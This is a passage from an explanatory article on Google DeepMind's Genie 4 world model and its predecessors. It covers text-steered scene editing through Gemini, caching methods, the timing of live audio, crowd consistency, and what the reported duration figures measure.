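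The model may still represent space internally. A network can encode the layout of a room in its activations without a list of coordinates that a programmer could open. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, makes this point about Genie 4, where viewers spotted a castle tower that changed from square to round. Such errors show that the scene is unreliable, but they don't establish what the network represents internally.

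According to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), Genie 3 can now start from a 360-degree panorama. The panorama shows the user's surroundings in every direction from one point, so the model does not have to invent what is behind them at the start, but it does not show areas hidden from that point, such as the far side of a wall.

### Promptable world events

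Genie 2 used text only for the first image, which Imagen 3 generated from a prompt. After that, the player could influence the world only with the keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 introduced *promptable world events*, the typed changes to a running scene that Genie 4 also accepts. In the notation of the first section, Genie 2 used $o_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$, and Genie 3 added $c_{1:t}$.

The text describing an event conflicts with the earlier frames. If the last minute of frames shows a dry street and the user asks for snow, a model that gave too much weight to the frames would keep the street dry, while one that gave too much weight to the text might replace the street with a different, snowy one. The model has to change what the text mentions and what follows from it (white roofs, perhaps footprints) and keep the rest. DeepMind has not explained how Genie 3 weighs the text against the frames.

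Events were meant for training software agents as well as for entertainment. With Genie 2, the team had started several runs from the same frame and varied the player's actions to produce "what if" cases for this training. Events make it possible to vary the surroundings too. An agent might walk down the same street twice, once undisturbed and once with a deer running out in front of it, which would rarely happen in ordinary play.

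### Genie 3's limits and Genie 4's

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limitations of Genie 3:

- **Actions.** An agent can directly perform only a narrow range of actions. Text events can do much more, but the agent doesn't necessarily carry them out itself.
- **Other agents.** Accurate simulation of several independent agents that interact in one environment remains a research problem.
- **Real places.** The model can't reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy.
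- **Lettering.** Clear text often appears only if the opening description includes it.
- **Duration.** The model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction, not hours.

*Create your own worlds* repeats all five limitations with small changes of wording. Google's list of limitations for Genie 4 still includes lettering, and Popular AI reports that it also includes complex interactions and spatial accuracy. These two overlap with the second and third items above but are worded more broadly, and "spatial accuracy" could cover the layout of an imaginary room as well as the map of a real city.

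The limit on duration certainly remains. 凤凰网, which cites The Verge, puts the longest coherent Genie 4 scene at two minutes.

The narrow range of actions also seems to have survived, judging by a tester's video that 凤凰网 describes. In it, a mouse in a suit sits at a Victorian tea table. The tester can steer the mouse with the keyboard but has no key to make it fly. Flight is still an event in the world, which the tester triggers by typing that the mouse grows wings and takes off.

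Genie 4's list of limitations also includes the drift of objects and visual details, which Genie 3's list did not. Google had acknowledged that inaccuracies accumulate in Genie 3, but only when discussing consistency, and it presented the problem as one the model largely overcame. Listing drift as a limitation doesn't mean that Genie 4 drifts more, since Google may have become more candid after a year of outside use.

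### The four models compared

Access widened more slowly than the specifications improved. Google DeepMind first gave access to Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators. By February 2026, anyone in the United States with a $250-a-month Google AI Ultra subscription could use it in 60-second sessions, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford.

The durations in the table are headline figures from Google or the press and do not all measure the same thing, so Genie 4's lower figure is not evidence that it is worse than Genie 3.

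| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | 4 December 2024 | 5 August 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| Starting input | Image | Image | Text at launch; panoramas later | Text, image or both |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 (training video) | Not given at launch | 720p | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only in the distilled version; frame rate not given at launch | 24 frames per second; 20–24 in the consumer version | 24 frames per second |
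| Sound | None | None | None | Native audio |
| Duration | Undisclosed | Up to 1 minute; mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | 2 minutes |
| Access | No public access to the trained model | No public access | Selected academics and creators, then AI Ultra subscribers | Selected testers, then AI Ultra subscribers and developers |

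## The saxophonist on the lake: steering a running scene through Gemini

One of Google's demonstrations of Genie 4 opens on a man in a loose brown suit playing the saxophone on a concrete platform that floats in a misty lake. A small twisted tree and a glowing amber sphere are also on the platform. While he plays, the user types requests that add a whale to the lake and change the weather to snow. 智东西 found the weather change fairly natural.

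Google DeepMind has published the opening prompt, which is more than 200 words long and comes with an image for the first frame. It mentions neither a whale nor snow, so Genie 4 had to add both to a scene that was already running. The prompt also includes instructions meant to apply to the whole session, such as muted colours, low contrast and a single continuous shot, so the snow had to match the faded film style of everything else.

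A second demonstration starts from a 19-word prompt describing a crowned crane walking across snow at dusk. Following the user's text, the model adds meteors to the sky and leads the crane to a piano in the snow. Adding a whale takes one change to the scene, but to reach the piano the crane has to turn, walk and stop, in that order. Google added Gemini for requests like this.

The recordings are of real-time sessions, but Google shortened them and describes the results as illustrative. They show that such edits can work, but not how long each edit took or how many attempts failed. Google does not appear to have published the plans Gemini made for either scene.

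### The guiding agent's loop

Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash, the guiding agent, for long coding jobs and autonomous agents, according to the technology site tbreak. 智东西 and Gangwar give matching accounts of the loop, which might run as follows for the crane (the wording of the plan is invented):

1. The user types a goal: "Shooting stars cross the sky and the crane walks to the piano."
2. Gemini splits the goal into steps. Meteors appear, the crane turns towards the piano, the crane walks, and the crane stops beside it.
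3. Genie 4 receives the text of the first step and renders the scene with that text in force.
4. Gemini watches the new frames and judges whether they show the step completed.
5. If they do, Gemini sends the next step. If the crane has wandered off towards the trees, it sends a correction.
6. If the user interrupts, Gemini revises the remaining steps. A request for a stream between the crane and the piano would call for a new step in which the bird crosses the water.

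In the notation of the first section, the text $c_t$ now depends on the frames as well as on what the user has typed:

$$c_t = G(u_{1:t-d},\; o_{1:t-d})$$

$G$ stands for Gemini, $u$ for the user's typed text, and $d$ for the delay, in frames, between the frame Gemini receives and the one where its instruction takes effect. This description is simplified, since Google has published no equation for the loop, but it shows that Genie 4 has two feedback loops. In the fast one, each frame becomes input for the next. In the slow one, frames shape the plan and the plan shapes later frames, so an error in a frame can also carry over into Gemini's instructions.

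Step 4 is difficult when the action is off camera. 雷峰网 suggests that such a system could give each step one of four states: in progress, completed, failed or awaiting confirmation. Suppose the user swings the camera up to the meteors just before the crane reaches the piano. The frames no longer show the crane, so Gemini should mark the step as awaiting confirmation and check again later. Google has not said whether Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps such records. When the camera comes back down, Genie 4 presumably draws the crane wherever the earlier frames and the current text make it likely to be. Since the text describes the crane walking to the piano, Genie 4 is more likely to show that it got there. This bias is a more serious problem when the scene is a robot test.

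Gemini also keeps guiding the scene between the user's inputs, according to 智东西. This matters most when the opening prompt gives little detail. One of Google's example prompts includes only that a show at the Royal Opera House has just finished and that the character is in the audience, so Genie 4 or Gemini has to supply what the crowd does next. Another describes a magician beside an open box with a peacock in it, but no trick.

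On its page, Google DeepMind promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences" in such scenes. 智东西 relays a stronger claim, that the combination of models produces *reliable* causality. The published clips can support the claim of plausibility, but showing reliability would require repeated trials with a count of failures, which Google hasn't released.

### What changed from Genie 3

Genie 3's promptable events were single changes, such as new weather. If one went wrong or stopped halfway, the user had to notice and type something else.

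Most people could not try promptable events at first. According to Google's announcement of *Project Genie*, its web application for subscribers, the first prototype did not include them. Subscribers could "remix" a world by building on its prompt, but this created a new world instead of changing the running one.

DeepMind connected Genie 3 to an AI agent, SIMA, which pursued goals inside the generated worlds. SIMA worked through the actions $a_t$, much as a player does, whereas the guiding agent works through the text $c_t$. If a fence stood between the crane and the piano, an agent with a player's controls would have to find a way round it, but Gemini could write that the crane hops over the fence or that the fence has a gap. This is very convenient for a film-maker, but it defeats the purpose of testing whether an agent can get past fences.

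A patient user could do some of Gemini's work by hand, typing one step, watching the result, and then typing the next. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* still advises users steering a live scene to "prompt one clear action or scene change at a time." This advice would be unnecessary if Gemini always split requests with several parts correctly, so such requests are probably still less reliable than simple ones.

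### Changing the text while the video runs

Whether the text comes from Gemini or from the user, Genie 4 has to absorb it without starting again.

The whale should change one patch of water and leave most other pixels roughly as they would have been. Snow changes nearly every pixel, but the man, the tree and the sphere must keep their identities. Actions already under way must also continue, so the man, who is in the middle of a phrase, should finish it. 雷峰网 makes the same point about a robot arm that has just picked up a game piece. After a new instruction to move the piece, the arm must change its path while keeping its grip and leaving the other pieces alone.

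Some text should also expire. "It is snowing" can stay in force for the rest of the session, but if "a whale surfaces" does too, new whales may keep appearing in the lake.

A new instruction can also contradict the opening prompt. One of Google's opening prompts asks for "exactly two axolotls, no more". If the user later types that a third one swims into view, that instruction has to change the number but leave the rest of the description (clear water, no aquarium, nothing that looks like a cartoon) intact. A language model is well suited to this, and Gemini could merge the instruction with the existing description and pass Genie 4 a consistent version. 智东西 reports that Gemini interprets each instruction in light of the surrounding scene, which fits this idea, but does not say what text Genie 4 receives.

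### One published method: recomputing the cache

*LongLive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working method for the next part of the problem. Its system generates video as a continuous stream and lets the user replace the prompt as it runs. It has no keyboard control, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here, but it has the same difficulty with text.

LongLive is a transformer, and it uses *attention* to consult earlier frames. Each part of the new frame produces a list of numbers called a query, $q$. Each part of the earlier frames has a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$. The model compares the query with every key and blends the values according to how well they match:

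$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the query, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. When the model draws the saxophone in a new frame, the relevant queries should match the keys from the saxophone in earlier frames, and the values then carry over its shape and colour.

The keys and values of old frames take time to compute, so the system stores them in a *cache*. But the network reads the prompt while it computes them. For an old frame $z_i$, the stored pair is

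$$(k_i, v_i) = f_\theta(z_i,\; c_{\text{old}})$$

so traces of the old prompt remain in the cache after the user has replaced it. Yang and colleagues compared three ways to handle this:

- Keep the cache. The video continues smoothly, but the old prompt keeps influencing it, and the model may respond late to the new one or ignore it.
- Empty the cache. The model follows the new prompt, but it has lost the earlier frames, so the picture jumps.
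- Recompute the cache. The system takes the frames it has already generated and runs them through the network again with the new prompt, which replaces each pair with $f_\theta(z_i, c_{\text{new}})$.

The third option worked best overall. The frames still show the man and the platform, so the scene continues, but the text influence in the cache now comes from the prompt that mentions the whale. The team also trained the model on prompt switches. LongLive has 1.3 billion parameters and generates 20.7 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 processor.

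Other researchers soon tried different trade-offs. *Infinity-RoPE* (Yesiltepe and colleagues, 2025) discards almost the whole cache when the prompt changes, keeping only an anchor frame from the start and the latest frame. This makes the model respond quickly and needs no extra training, but it would work poorly for an explorable world, because the model would lose anything that had left the view between those two frames. *MemFlow* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the new prompt to search the history for the most relevant frames. If the user asked for the whale to come back, such a system could look up the frames that contained it.

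None of these methods specifies which objects a request concerns, so the model has to learn from its training videos that a whale belongs in the water and doesn't affect the man's suit.

DeepMind has not disclosed its method, so Genie 4 may use one of these or something quite different. One weak clue is that typed text takes at least twice as long to take effect as a key press. Recomputing a long history would cause this gap, because the model would have to process the stored frames again before drawing the next one. But the gap could equally come from Gemini interpreting the text, or from a safety check on it.

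### Planning takes time, and the scene doesn't wait

If Genie 4 paused whenever Gemini was thinking, the scene would freeze for the user. If it keeps running, each of Gemini's instructions is based on a scene that has already changed. 雷峰网 illustrates this with a motorcycle approaching a red light. The numbers below are made up to show the size of the effect.

Suppose the motorcycle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and Gemini takes 1.5 seconds to process a frame and send the instruction to stop. In that time, Genie 4 generates 1.5 × 24 = 36 frames and the motorcycle covers 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, for a total of 41.25 metres. If the stop line was 40 metres away in the frame Gemini processed, the motorcycle stops 1.25 metres past it. With no delay, it would have stopped about 21 metres before the line.

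If the text needs another second to take effect, the total delay is 60 frames, during which the motorcycle travels 37.5 metres. It is then only 2.5 metres from the line when the instruction to stop takes effect. A game engine would calculate the braking and send the rider through the red light. Genie 4 doesn't make that calculation, so it might show the motorcycle stopping impossibly fast, let it run the light, or turn the light green.

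The same delay hardly matters for the crane. A bird walking at half a metre per second covers 75 centimetres in 1.5 seconds, and it can turn slightly late without causing a problem. The saxophonist stays in one place. Both demonstrations are easy cases for timing, so we can learn little from them about how well the guiding agent would cope with fast events.

The delay probably also varies. According to tbreak, Google attributes the strength of Gemini 3.8 Flash to the extra reasoning steps it runs on complex tasks. If the model does the same when it guides Genie 4, the delay will be longest when the situation is most complicated. Google could limit the amount of reasoning, but the plan would be somewhat worse.

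雷峰网 proposes several remedies borrowed from machine control. The main one divides the work by speed, so the world model handles frame-to-frame changes and the agent acts only at important events. For the motorcycle, Gemini might write well in advance that the rider slows down near the light and stops at the line. Genie 4 would then time the braking from its own recent frames, so a delay of a second or two would do little harm.

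Each instruction could also include the time of the frame Gemini based it on and a condition such as "only if the motorcycle has not reached the line". The system would check the condition before using the text and drop the instruction if it was out of date. Continuous actions need defined points where a new instruction can interrupt them. If the crane has one foot in the air when the user asks it to fly, it should finish or abandon the step believably before it opens its wings. DeepMind has not published how Genie 4 schedules any of this.

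### What goes wrong after many edits

Google warns of more drift after several complex edits, but doesn't specify how many edits that means or which kinds do the most damage.

A rough calculation suggests that a scene could survive only a few edits intact. The saxophonist's platform has about six things worth preserving: the man, the tree, the sphere, the ferns, the grasses and the platform itself. Suppose each edit has a 95% chance of leaving any one of them intact, independently of the others. The chance that all six survive one edit is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. After five edits it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. An error rate that would be hard to notice in a single edit would therefore spoil most scenes after five. Real failures are surely not independent, since one bad edit can damage several objects at once.

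The way the cache works gives some reasons to expect trouble. If the system keeps old cache entries, traces of several outdated prompts may pile up. If it recomputes them, it starts from frames that already contain errors from earlier edits and carries those errors forward as part of the scene. A fern that turned into a bush during the snowfall would stay a bush. Contradictory text adds to the problem, and contradictions become more likely as the user types more.

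Gemini may help or hurt here. It can detect that the amber sphere has disappeared and send a prompt to restore it. But each correction is another edit, and an eight-step plan may turn the user's single prompt into eight text edits. Google has not published a comparison of long sessions with and without Gemini guiding them.

### Hybrid world models

Tejas Kulkarni of Google expects "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code as well as text, which would extend the division of labour between the two models. In a remark Slashdot quotes from TechCrunch, he describes Genie as "simulating reality at different levels of abstraction". According to 智东西, in Google's version of the idea Gemini handles the world's structure and the story's timeline, while Genie generates what the world looks and sounds like at each moment and how it reacts.

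So far Google has shown the text half of this. In its robotics experiment, for example, the larger Gemini 4 Argon passes the steps of a plan to Genie 4 as captions while the scene runs. Kulkarni said people will see more of the combination with code in future.

Code would handle things that generated video is bad at. A short program could count how many times the whale has surfaced, keep the score of a game or make night fall after exactly 90 seconds. It could also record that the piano stands 20 metres north of the crane, even when neither is in view. The program would store some of the facts that a game engine normally does, while Genie would still generate the picture.

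The difficulty is keeping the list and the picture in agreement. 雷峰网 gives the example of a door that the event log records as closed but the world model draws open when the user returns. Someone may have opened the door before the log was updated, or the picture may be wrong. This conflict can't arise in a game engine, because the program draws the door from the record. A hybrid system has to choose between the log and the picture, and if it chooses the log, it has to make Genie close the door without changing the rest of the room.

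## The dragon flight and the motorcycle ride: sound generated with the picture

Genie 3's worlds were silent, and Gangwar describes Genie 4 as Google's first real-time world model to generate audio.

In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the user rides a black dragon at 140 km/h through a racecourse in the mountains. The prompt ends with a list of sounds: deep wingbeats, roaring wind, a distant volcanic rumble and crackling embers. The dragon is on screen, so each wingbeat should coincide with a downstroke. The rest of the prompt mentions no volcano or fire, so Genie 4 has to take the rumble and the crackling from the text, and the user may never see what makes them.

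The motorcycle prompt describes two young lovers riding across a bridge outside Hong Kong at dawn, in the style of a 1995 romantic film. It specifies their worried expressions and the orange streetlights but doesn't mention an engine, wind or dialogue. Genie 4 has to add the engine sound without being told to, at the right volume for such a close shot. The two faces dominate the frame, and the passenger's open-face helmet leaves her mouth visible. If she speaks, viewers will easily notice when her lips don't match the words.

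智东西 describes a third example, in which a deer wades across the river in the stained-glass landscape and the user hears running water. The opening prompt mentions neither a deer nor any sound, so this is the best evidence of the three that Genie 4 ties sounds to events, although the text that introduced the deer may also have specified the sound. The river is meant to be glass, so Genie 4 apparently based the sound on the river's movement, or on the word "river", rather than on its material.

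Google names three kinds of sound: ambient sound, music and dialogue. Wind in the leaves and waves on a beach are ambient, and their exact timing rarely matters. The clearest example of music is the saxophonist on the lake, whose playing 智东西 found rather sad, in keeping with the bleak scene. The prompt for the scene excludes background music, so every note should match his fingers and breathing. In dialogue, characters answer what the user types or react to events around them. Rivas and Kumar promise audio that "adapts as the scene unfolds" in their November release post, which the Japanese AI news site らぼまる quotes in *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026).

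### Why live sound is harder

A video generator can plan the sound of a clip around its ending, as it does the picture. Genie 4 can't know whether a watermelon will smash, because that depends on the user. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniForcing*, write the difference as a change in what the model may consult:

$$p(z_i \mid z_{1:N},\; c) \;\longrightarrow\; p(z_i \mid z_{1:i},\; c)$$

$z_i$ is one piece of the compressed sound or picture, $N$ is the number of pieces in the clip and $c$ is the text. The model uses the whole clip on the left, and only what has happened so far on the right. The difference matters because some sounds need preparation. A speaker breathes in before a sentence and closes the lips before a "b", and music builds to a climax.

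Live sound also can't pause. When a frame is late, the screen can repeat the previous one and few people will notice, but late sound causes an audible gap or click. At 48,000 samples per second, a common audio rate for video, every frame needs 2,000 new samples for each stereo channel. A system can keep some sound in reserve, but it generated that sound before the user's latest key press, so a 200-millisecond reserve delays every audible reaction by 200 milliseconds.

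Impacts need the most precise timing. According to the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.1359, television viewers on average begin to notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, and they find it unacceptable beyond about 90 early or 185 late. At 42 milliseconds per frame, the splash of the deer's hoof can come about three frames late before most people notice, but only one frame early.

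The asymmetry probably comes from everyday experience, since light travels faster than sound. We hear a splash 43 metres away 125 milliseconds after we see it, and we never hear one first. This helps a live model, which can wait until the hoof touches the water to make the sound, as long as it does so quickly enough.

### Adding sound to a finished frame

In the simplest design, one model generates the picture and a second uses that picture to generate the sound. Most earlier models of the second type need the entire clip, but *LiveAudio* (2026) describes one that works live, generating sound in blocks based only on video that has already played. *LiveAudio* converts a model that used whole clips, then distills it so that each block takes only a few steps. The resulting model takes 0.79 seconds to generate a second of sound on one Nvidia A100 processor.

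LiveAudio's first sound arrives after 143 milliseconds. If a world model showed each frame immediately and the sound always lagged by that much, the mismatch would be noticeable but still acceptable by the broadcasting thresholds. Delaying the picture by 143 milliseconds would synchronize the two, but every key press would take that much longer to show.

In principle, generating the picture first loses nothing. Split the observation into a picture $x_t$ and a sound $y_t$, and let $h_t$ stand for the whole history of pictures, sounds, actions and text. The rules of probability give

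$$p(x_{t+1},\, y_{t+1} \mid h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1},\, h_t)$$

The first factor is the picture model and the second is the sound model. But the picture model usually receives no sound, so the earlier $y$ terms drop out of its history. If the sound model adds a crack of thunder behind the dragon, the dragon can't flinch in response, because the thunder isn't part of the picture model's input. Su and colleagues also object that such pairs of models have difficulty showing actions that respond to a sudden noise. This matters even more in conversation, where one character has to react to what another has just said.

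### Generating both together

Joint models avoid this problem by letting sound and picture influence each other while the model generates both. *Vorch-Streamer* (2026) describes two such models, each with one network for sound and another for picture. Ovi's networks share the same design, while LTX-2's are unequal, with 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for audio. The two networks exchange information through attention, the mechanism from the previous section. When LTX-2 generates the sound of a hoof, the audio network's queries can find the part of the picture that contains the hoof, and the video network can draw on the sound in the same way.

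Other models use a single network for sound and picture. According to *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026), Cosmos 3 and MiniMax-H3 put the tokens for both into one sequence, which the network processes. Google's Veo 3 is also a joint model. Su and colleagues describe it as compressing sound and video with separate encoders, then generating both in sync in a single pass. They add that Veo 3 and LTX-2 are unsuitable for live use because they process the entire clip at once. LTX-2 needs 197 seconds to generate a five-second clip.

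Su and colleagues turned LTX-2 into a live generator called OmniForcing, which works in one-second blocks. The model can use both earlier and later moments within a block, so it can still place the sound of a splash at the moment of contact, but it can't use anything from the next block.

A block contains 3 compressed video frames of 384 tokens each, or 1,152 tokens, but only 25 audio tokens. Training collapsed because, with so few audio tokens, nearly all the attention weight fell on a single one. Small changes in the attention scores then produced enormous changes in the training signal. The team added 16 artificial tokens that represent no particular moment and can absorb spare weight. Training was stable with four or more of these tokens but still failed with one or two. The team also trained the model on its own output, because small errors in sound and picture can otherwise build up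 until the two no longer match.

OmniForcing starts playing after about 0.7 seconds and then sustains 25 frames per second on one processor. Su and colleagues compared its synchrony with that of other systems using DeSync. For this score, a separate network called Synchformer estimates the offset between sound and picture in seconds, so a lower score means better synchrony.

| System | How it makes the sound | DeSync | Time per clip |
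|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | With the picture, whole clip at once | 0.384 | 197 s |
| OmniForcing | With the picture, one second at a time | 0.392 | 5.7 s |
| JavisDiT++ | With the picture, whole clip at once | 0.832 | 10 s |
| MMAudio | After the picture | 0.849 | 15 s |
| JavisDiT | With the picture, whole clip at once | 1.039 | 30 s |

By this score, the live version of LTX-2 did almost as well as the original. But its JavisScore, another measure of synchrony, fell from 0.253 to 0.208 (higher is better), and its sound quality also declined somewhat. The team attributes these losses to the live version's lack of access to future content.

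The table is weaker evidence for joint generation than it appears. MMAudio, which adds sound afterwards, scores about the same as one joint model, JavisDiT++, and better than another, JavisDiT. LTX-2 has 19 billion parameters and JavisDiT++ has 2.1 billion, so size and training may explain more of the gap than the design does. LiveAudio also synchronized better than the whole-clip model it was adapted from, even though, unlike that model, it could not look ahead.

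DeSync also can't show whether a splash lands on the right frame, because Synchformer chooses among offsets 0.2 seconds apart, or nearly five frames. A scene of steady wind has no event to line up. The score is therefore useful mainly for ranking systems, and 0.39 seconds is not a reliable measure of the actual delay, though a delay that long would be far outside the broadcasting tolerance.

One-second blocks would also be too slow for a world that responds to keys, because a key pressed just after a block began would have no effect for almost a second. Genie 4 responds faster than that, so if it generates in blocks, they are probably shorter than half a second. Each block would then give it a shorter stretch than OmniForcing has in which to arrange sound and picture around an impact. *Vorch-Streamer*, which also adapts LTX-2, reaches 27 frames per second, but like OmniForcing it has no navigation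 keys.

### World models with sound

*EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put sound in an explorable world before Google did. Presented in August 2026, the model generates 720p video with environmental sound, music and speech while the user moves through the world. The research academy of JD, the Chinese online retailer, led the work, and several members of the project had also worked on OmniForcing. EchoWM builds on a later version of LTX-2.

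Their comparison of other interactive world models lists sound for only one, Happy Oyster, which has environmental sound and music but no speech. Genie 3, LingBot-World, SANA-WM, DreamX-World 1.0 and two versions of Matrix-Game have no sound. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) lists native sound as future work and suggests that sound could also be an input, so that a noise would affect what happens next in the scene.

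Zhang and colleagues had a data problem that Google must have faced too. To learn that a key press leads to a footstep, a model needs recordings with both sound and exact movements. Internet video has plenty of sound but no record of the controls, while the team's simulations in Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine, had exact movements but no natural sound. Scripted recordings of commercial games helped because they kept the game's own footsteps, collisions and dialogue. But clips with speech had much less camera movement, with a median of 3.9 on the team's scale of distance, compared with 12.7 for the clips chosen to teach movement.

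The team trained the model in three stages. They first taught it sound and picture together, then froze most of the network and taught it to follow movement with the sound switched off. Finally, they trained everything together on a smaller set of clips that suited both kinds of training.

EchoWM sends the user's movement commands only to the video half, so they affect the audio half only through the picture. If the user holds "forward" while the character is stuck against a wall, the picture shows nobody walking, and there should be no footsteps. A model that linked sound directly to the key might play footsteps anyway.

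Google has not disclosed whether Genie 4 uses a joint model for sound and picture or a separate sound model running live alongside the picture. "Natively generated" rules out a soundtrack added later, but it could describe either design. Google had already built a joint model, Veo 3, which is some reason to expect one here. The volcanic rumble is consistent with both designs, because either could receive the text.

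### Characters that talk

Speech combines all of these timing problems, and something also has to generate the character's lines. Google hasn't explained whether the guiding agent writes them and passes them to Genie 4 as text, or whether Genie 4 generates them itself. To talk with a character, the user presumably types a question and hears the answer after the usual one to two seconds, while people talking to each other usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second.

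Some other systems accept speech directly. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists Vidu S1 and S2, in which the user controls an animated character by talking. It also describes Wan-Streamer as "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. These systems are closer to video calls with a generated person than to worlds a user can explore.

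A voice is also harder to keep consistent than a face. Genie 4 can copy the motorcyclist's face from frame to frame while it stays in view, but it has no voice to copy while he is silent. If he is silent for longer than the model's memory lasts, his voice may be different when he speaks again.

*Video = World + Event Stream* (2026) describes a remedy for a live character. Its system keeps the character's voice and appearance, the background sound, and the look of the place as fixed settings, and treats each spoken line as an event within them. EchoWM instead always keeps the session's opening and most recent moments in its cache. This should help with a character who speaks at the start, but not with one who first speaks halfway through and then falls silent. Google hasn't described a comparable mechanism for Genie 4.

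Google DeepMind lists audio among Genie 4's limitations and says real-time accuracy "remains an area of ongoing research and improvement." This could refer to the wrong sound, the right sound at the wrong time, or garbled speech. Google has not published a synchrony score, and its shortened recordings make it hard to judge whether a voice lasts through a whole session. Coverage since the November release has mostly repeated the company's description, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of dialogue, lip movement or voice consistency. Subscribers could run a basic test by having the motorcyclist say a sentence, stay silent for 30 seconds, and then repeat it.

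## The crowded train station: physics, human motion and the two-minute limit

Another of Google DeepMind's demonstrations puts the user on the platform of a rural Japanese train station in the 1980s. A long, deep-red train stands on the nearest track. Passengers board it or wait with their luggage, while an inspector in a dark navy uniform stands watching near the camera. Genie 4 has far more to keep track of here than in the lake scene with its one saxophonist, because dozens of people are moving separately.

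Google DeepMind's published opening prompt gives the position of the train four times, ending with "no distant train". It specifies a full platform at least as often. Whoever wrote it had probably seen the model put the train on a far track and thin out the crowd. The prompt for the two axolotls ends similarly, with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!"

### What has to stay fixed

Some things at the station should never change. The prompt calls the man in navy "the only railway inspector", so a second inspector at the far end of the platform would be a mistake. The inspector must keep his face and uniform, and the track, platform and mountains must stay where they are when the user looks away and back.

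The passengers are harder to simulate because the crowd is supposed to change. If 60 people are on the platform and 20 board the train, 40 should remain unless others arrive. A game engine would track this by moving 20 entries from one list to another. Genie 4 has a picture of a crowd and a text prompt for a dense one. If that prompt applies for the whole session, the model may fill the gaps with people who appear from nowhere.

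If a woman with a yellow suitcase walks behind a pillar, the same woman should come out on the other side. According to Popular AI, another plausible commuter isn't enough if the original person has effectively disappeared. A viewer who wasn't watching her would notice nothing wrong, so such errors are easy to miss in a short clip.

Distant passengers may be too small for the model to represent as distinct individuals. If the tokens Google bills for correspond to units the model uses internally, each one covers about 62 by 62 pixels. A passenger at the far end of the platform might be 50 pixels tall and share a token with the people on either side, which would leave the model very little room to record details such as glasses.

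The published evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that Genie 4 can get counts and identities wrong. In the video of the mouse at the tea table, the tester typed that a porcupine walks past, and 凤凰网 reports that a whole row of them came out from behind the coffee cup. Popular AI collected reports from viewers on the forum Hacker News, who saw a second castle appear during the dragon flight and a helmet appear on a rider in the motorcycle scene. The prompt for that scene says that the driver wears no helmet and his passenger wears one. The model may have copied the passenger's helmet onto the driver, or responded to the word "helmet" but not to the "no".

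### People in motion

Google claims that Genie 4 has better physics and more natural people than Genie 3. Its physics examples include a maple seed spinning as it falls and silk rippling in the wind. The station is its example of people moving through a crowd. Google DeepMind makes separate claims about movement and behavior when it promises characters that "move – and behave – naturally".

Whether movement looks natural depends largely on contact with the ground. If a passenger takes two 70-centimetre steps a second, the body should advance at 1.4 metres per second. If the model moves the body at only 1 metre per second, each planted foot has to slide back 20 centimetres along the platform. Animators call this foot sliding, and people notice it quickly because they have watched others walk all their lives. A model that learned from video has no rule that keeps a planted foot still, only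 many examples of it in the training data.

Crowds add *occlusion*, where one person hides part of another. When two passengers cross paths, their four legs occupy a small area, and the model has to assign two legs to each person again as they separate. A mistake can change someone's coat or merge two people into one.

Natural behaviour also requires people to react to each other. Two passengers about to collide should each start to step aside, in a direction that depends on the other's movement. Someone boarding the train should wait for people to get off. Google DeepMind lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem, so the station demonstration comes close to one of the model's stated weaknesses. The company has published no measurements of human motion, such as how often feet slide or what share of people reappear unchanged after something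 blocks them from view.

### What "two minutes" measures

Reports on Genie 4 and its predecessor give durations from one minute to several minutes, but these durations measure different things. The *consistency horizon* is how long a generated world keeps its objects, layout and appearance stable. *Visual memory* is how long the model retains what a place looked like. The *session limit* is how long a user can play, and the company can set it because of cost.

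| Model | Duration | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Up to 2 minutes | Consistency of the scene | Gangwar |
| Genie 4 | Around a minute | Continuous interaction | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 3 | A few minutes | Consistency of the scene | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Up to 1 minute | Visual memory | The Decoder |
| Genie 3 | 60 seconds at first, now 3 minutes | Session limit for subscribers | overfeed.news |

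Gangwar and the TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot describe Genie 4's two minutes as double Genie 3's limit. That limit can't be how long Genie 3 stayed consistent, which Google had put at a few minutes. 凤凰网, drawing on The Verge, specifies that two minutes is twice the figure for the trial version of Genie 3, which ran in 60-second sessions. The comparison is therefore between the length of a coherent Genie 4 scene and a limit Google had set in its web application, which is weak evidence of progress in the underlying models.

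The comparison also went out of date within a month. According to overfeed.news, Google announced on 18 November that Genie 3 worlds can now run for three minutes. A subscriber can therefore explore a silent Genie 3 world for longer than any run reported for Genie 4.

Google has not explained why its page gives "around a minute" when the press reported two minutes. Two minutes may be the best case and one minute what users should expect, or Google may have set a lower limit for the public release than for the October testers. The first explanation would fit Genie 2, whose one-minute figure was a best case.

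### A horizon depends on the failure rate you accept

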